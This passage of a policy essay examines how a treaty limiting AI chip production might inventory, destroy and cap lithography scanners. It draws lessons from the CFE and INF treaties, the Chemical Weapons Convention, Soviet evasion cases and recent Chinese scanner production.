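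Suppose one state can make 1,000 tonnes a year and another 400, and the agreed level is 200. The larger producer cuts its capacity to 600 and then 200, and the smaller to 300 and then 200, so the gap between them shrinks from 600 tonnes to 300 and then to zero. Both destroy their remaining capacity in the last two years.

The Convention also required owners to disable their plants within 90 days of its entry into force, long before they had to demolish them. Early shutdown matters more for scanners than for tanks, because a scanner awaiting destruction can keep printing chips. On the earlier estimate of 1.4 million AI processors a year, one EUV scanner left running until month 40 could help make more than 4.5 million. It would be better to start by shutting down all the scanners due for destruction, and then destroy them in stages.

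### Tanks beyond the Urals

The CFE treaty's limits applied only west of the Ural Mountains. Between January 1989 and the treaty's signing in November 1990, the Soviet Union moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces east of them. These are its own figures, from FAS's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). About half of the tanks went to units in the east and the rest into storage.

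A British minister told Parliament in March 1991 that the move was "not illegal under the treaty" but created a threatening stockpile just outside the treaty's area (Hansard, 1991). According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), the Soviet Union moved the weapons because it was already cutting its forces and withdrawing from Eastern Europe, and because its military wanted to avoid destroying them. American officials had expected the treaty to eliminate about 100,000 Soviet items, but it required the elimination of only about 23,000.

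The treaty based the amount a state had to destroy on its holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever was greater. A state therefore could not reduce that amount by moving tanks out between those two dates, but the rule did not cover moves made in the months before signature.

The Soviet Union also tried to exempt weapons inside Europe by assigning them to naval infantry, coastal defence and missile forces. NATO members held up ratification over both issues. In June 1991 the Soviet Union accepted binding limits on the naval and coastal weapons and agreed to make extra reductions to match. It also made a political promise to destroy or convert 14,500 of the items beyond the Urals, about a quarter of the number it had moved, and not to store the others in a way that allowed a rapid return.

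Inspectors had no right to watch Russia destroy weapons east of the Urals, so other states relied mainly on satellites. The work also took much longer than planned. Six weeks before the deadline at the end of 1995, a Russian general cited the cost and asked for three more years, according to FAS's *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*. The parties agreed on a new deadline of 2000. Russia missed that deadline too for tanks, and temporarily counted up to 2,300 armoured vehicles in their place. It destroyed the last of the 6,000 tanks twelve years after promising to, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* reports.

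Inspectors could verify the destruction of tanks in Ukraine under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe without learning anything about the thousands of tanks in Siberia. The treaty's main protection against a build-up there was the right to withdraw. FAS's *Inspections and Verification* describes a clause that let a state leave with 150 days' notice if another state increased its weapons outside the treaty's scope enough to threaten the balance in Europe.

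### The missing SS-23 missiles

The SS-23 was a Soviet missile in the INF Treaty's shorter-range class. The Soviet Union declared 200 of them when it signed the treaty in December 1987 and 239 when the treaty took effect six months later. By October 1989 it said they were all gone. In March 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23s of its own. Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, describes these events with some anger. He was the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee and a sceptic about arms control, but his main point, that American intelligence had not known about the East German missiles, is hard to dispute.

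The Soviet Union had given 24 missiles each to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria two years before signing the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The Soviet Union argued that it had not violated the treaty, because the transfers came before it and the three countries were not parties to it. The United States accused the Soviet Union of negotiating in bad faith.

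Washington then had to persuade the new owners one at a time. It first got them to destroy the connecting sections that would have let the missiles carry nuclear warheads. Germany and the Czech Republic scrapped their missiles, but Slovakia and Bulgaria refused for years, citing cost, pollution and national security. Slovakia finished in October 2000, and the United States paid the cost of about $300,000, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Slovakia Destroys SS-23 Missiles* (2000). Bulgaria gave in after the American embassy warned that keeping the missiles would block its entry into NATO, as BTA's *Bulgaria Completes Demolition of SS-23, Scud, FROG Missile Systems* recounts. Its chief of general staff had said he would rather have helicopters and ships than money, according to Ivanova's *Bulgaria Reaffirms Plan to Destroy SS-23 Missiles* (2002). Bulgaria destroyed its last missiles in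 October 2002, almost 15 years after the treaty was signed.

If the counts of 239 declared and 72 undeclared SS-23s are both right, the Soviet declaration left out nearly a quarter of the missiles it might have covered. Inspectors could not have discovered this by watching the declared missiles burn. A complete set of factory serial numbers might have revealed it, because the numbers of the 72 would have been missing from the elimination records.

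For scanners, both cases suggest an early cut-off date. The inventory could start with every machine the makers had delivered by a date two years before negotiations began, wherever it is now. If a state had since sold 30 scanners to a friendly country outside the agreement, those 30 would still count against the seller until inspectors saw them destroyed or the buyer joined. The agreement should cover all of each member's territory. It would also need a cap on exemptions, since an owner could relabel a production scanner as a research machine, much as the Soviet Union relabelled tanks as naval equipment.

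### New scanners and the yearly stock

Even a complete opening inventory goes out of date if factories keep making scanners. The parties can keep track with a simple calculation:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ − Dₜ + Nₜ + Rₜ

The number of scanners falls over a year only if owners destroy more than the total added. That total includes new scanners delivered to owners, scanners rebuilt from salvaged parts, and scanners restored after a conversion. If ASML builds as many EUV scanners as it plans in 2027, owners would have to destroy more than 85 that year to reduce the stock.

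For immersion scanners, the parties would also have to count Chinese production. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, Reuters, July 2026) identifies the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set up the company in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and it has since absorbed teams from the Chinese lithography firms SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to The Information.

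Two days after the Reuters story, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that testing in chip factories had begun. No results from those tests appear to be public. Potkin's source said that the machine needed more testing and remained far behind ASML's. JPMorgan analysts similarly said that a handful of machines proves little about accuracy, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, expects the first viable Chinese scanner for 7-nanometre-class chips in 2038.

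Those doubts are reasonable, but even mediocre scanners would affect the count. Suppose China agreed to destroy 100 immersion scanners over five years, starting in 2027. It would begin with about 343 from ASML and five from Aishengna. Suppose also that Aishengna reached its target of 20 in 2027 and then stayed there, and that workshops rebuilt two ASML machines a year from parts.

| Year | Opening stock | Destroyed | New | Rebuilt | Closing stock |
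| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 348 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 350 |
| 2028 | 350 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 352 |
| 2029 | 352 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 354 |
| 2030 | 354 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 356 |
| 2031 | 356 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 358 |

Inspectors would have correctly certified the destruction of 100 scanners, and China would have ten more than when it started.

Capacity would still fall, because the new machines are worse. If an Aishengna scanner counts as half an ASML scanner, and all the scanners destroyed came from ASML, the stock would drop from the equivalent of 345.5 ASML machines to 305.5, or by about 12%. Without any new or rebuilt scanners, it would drop by 29%. The factor of one half is a guess, and it would rise as Aishengna improved.

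An agreement could prevent this with a production ban, like the INF Treaty's, or with a ceiling. The CFE Treaty let factories keep making tanks and did not count unfinished ones, but a state at its ceiling had to scrap an old tank before adding a new one. A ceiling would suit scanners if the parties wanted chipmakers to keep replacing old machines. It should count a scanner as soon as the factory has installed the optics, or a state could keep dozens of nearly finished machines outside the limit.

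### How quickly a state could rebuild

Rebuilding time is how long a state would need to regain the scanner capacity it gave up. A rough estimate is:

T = d + G / n

Here d is the delay before the state can make its first scanner, G is the number it wants to replace, and n is how many it can make or rebuild each year. A state that has lost 100 scanners and has a factory making 20 a year needs five years to replace them. If the factory doubles its output every year, it needs only two and a half. If the agreement has closed the factory and reopening it takes three years, replacing the scanners at 20 a year takes eight years in total. These examples assume that the new scanners are as good as the old ones.

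The delay d deserves at least as much attention as the total, since a few scanners can make a dangerous number of AI chips. It also depends the most on what the agreement leaves behind. If a factory is still running, there is almost no delay. Closing it lengthens the delay, but copies of the designs fit on a few disks, and the same team could keep its skills by moving to a company that makes microscopes or inspection tools. This head start should fade over 20 or 30 years as people retire and suppliers close, but probably not much over five.

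Restricting foreign sales can make the problem worse. Sterling, in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, quotes the Dutch researcher Sanne van der Lugt as saying that American export controls "created a business case for Chinese lithography". A chipmaker that cannot rely on ASML will accept a weaker local scanner, and its purchases will fund improvements to that scanner. An agreement that ended ASML's sales but left domestic factories alone would have the same effect.

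The estimate is longer for some states because they lack other supplies besides scanners. James reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive film used in immersion lithography. A state cut off from foreign suppliers would have to make the film as well as the scanners, although it could work on both at once.

AI-assisted engineering could shorten rebuilding time, though no published study appears to measure this for scanners. What follows is inference. Suppose a state needs E years of design, programming and analysis and P years of physical work, one after the other, and AI makes the first part a times faster:

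T = E / a + P

If the engineering takes six years and the physical work takes four, making the engineering three times faster cuts the total from ten years to six. Making it ten times faster cuts the total only to 4.6, because growing the crystals, polishing the lenses and testing how long the glass lasts under a laser still take four years. AI could shorten some of that work too, for example by predicting which glass will fail or reducing the number of polishing cycles. But the physical work still sets a minimum time for rebuilding, which is longer for EUV mirrors than for wafer stages or software.

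Scher and colleagues warn that the longer the world waits to make an agreement, the more likely supply bottlenecks are to loosen. Since their draft leaves existing AI models in use, a state could have good engineering help from them as soon as it decided to rebuild. If rebuilding was estimated before signature to take ten years, that estimate might be badly out of date three years later. The annual review of listed parts should therefore update the estimate too, and a large fall could justify stricter limits on scanner factories.

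### Schedules for unequal fleets

States would start with very different numbers of scanners. Suppose state A has 300 comparable machines, state B has 100, and they agree to destroy 200 between them. Each could destroy the same number, each could destroy the same percentage, or they could aim to end up with equal capacity.

| Schedule | A destroys | B destroys | Left halfway (A, B) | Left at the end (A, B) |
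| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 250, 50 | 200, 0 |
| Equal percentages | 150 | 50 | 225, 75 | 150, 50 |
| Equal remaining capacity | 200 | 0 | 200, 100 | 100, 100 |

Destroying equal numbers of scanners would leave B with none and A with 200, so B would refuse even though the rule sounds fair. None of the three treaties worked this way.

If both sides destroy equal percentages of their scanners, the ratio stays at three to one throughout. This rule is simple and neither side gains on the other midway, so it may be the easiest to agree on for a modest first cut. B would object that the agreement makes its inferiority permanent.

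Equal remaining capacity is closest to what the treaties did. The CFE Treaty aimed at equal ceilings for the two alliances, the INF Treaty at zero for both sides, and the Convention at a common level before zero. This gives both sides the most security at the end, but A has to do all the early destruction and would want something in return. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted that the CFE Treaty would require about 23,000 Soviet reductions and no American ones, and thought such a ratio would probably never occur again. The Soviet Union accepted those terms when it was already withdrawing from Eastern Europe, and neither the United States nor China is in that position now.

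Real fleets are harder to compare than these. China has hundreds of immersion scanners but, according to ASML, has never received an EUV scanner from the company. A rule that covered only EUV scanners would require China to destroy nothing, while a rule that covered only immersion scanners would let the other side keep its best machines. The parties would need a common unit, like the Convention's tonnes of agent. One candidate is the number of wafers a fleet could finish each month at a specified quality. The parties would argue over how many immersion scanners equal one EUV scanner, and the answer would change as multiple patterning improved. They would also have to decide whether Taiwan, South Korea and Japan counted with the United States, since most of that side's EUV scanners are outside the United States.

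Parties with equal capacity on the final day can still rebuild at different speeds. If A and B each keep 100 scanners but only B has a factory, which makes 20 a year, B would have 140 two years after the agreement collapsed. For the two to be equal at that point, B would have to keep only 60. It could reasonably object that a factory is worth less than finished machines, because the other parties might bomb it or cut off its supplies. B could instead keep all 100 scanners and close the factory under inspection, but it would then depend on foreign companies for repairs.
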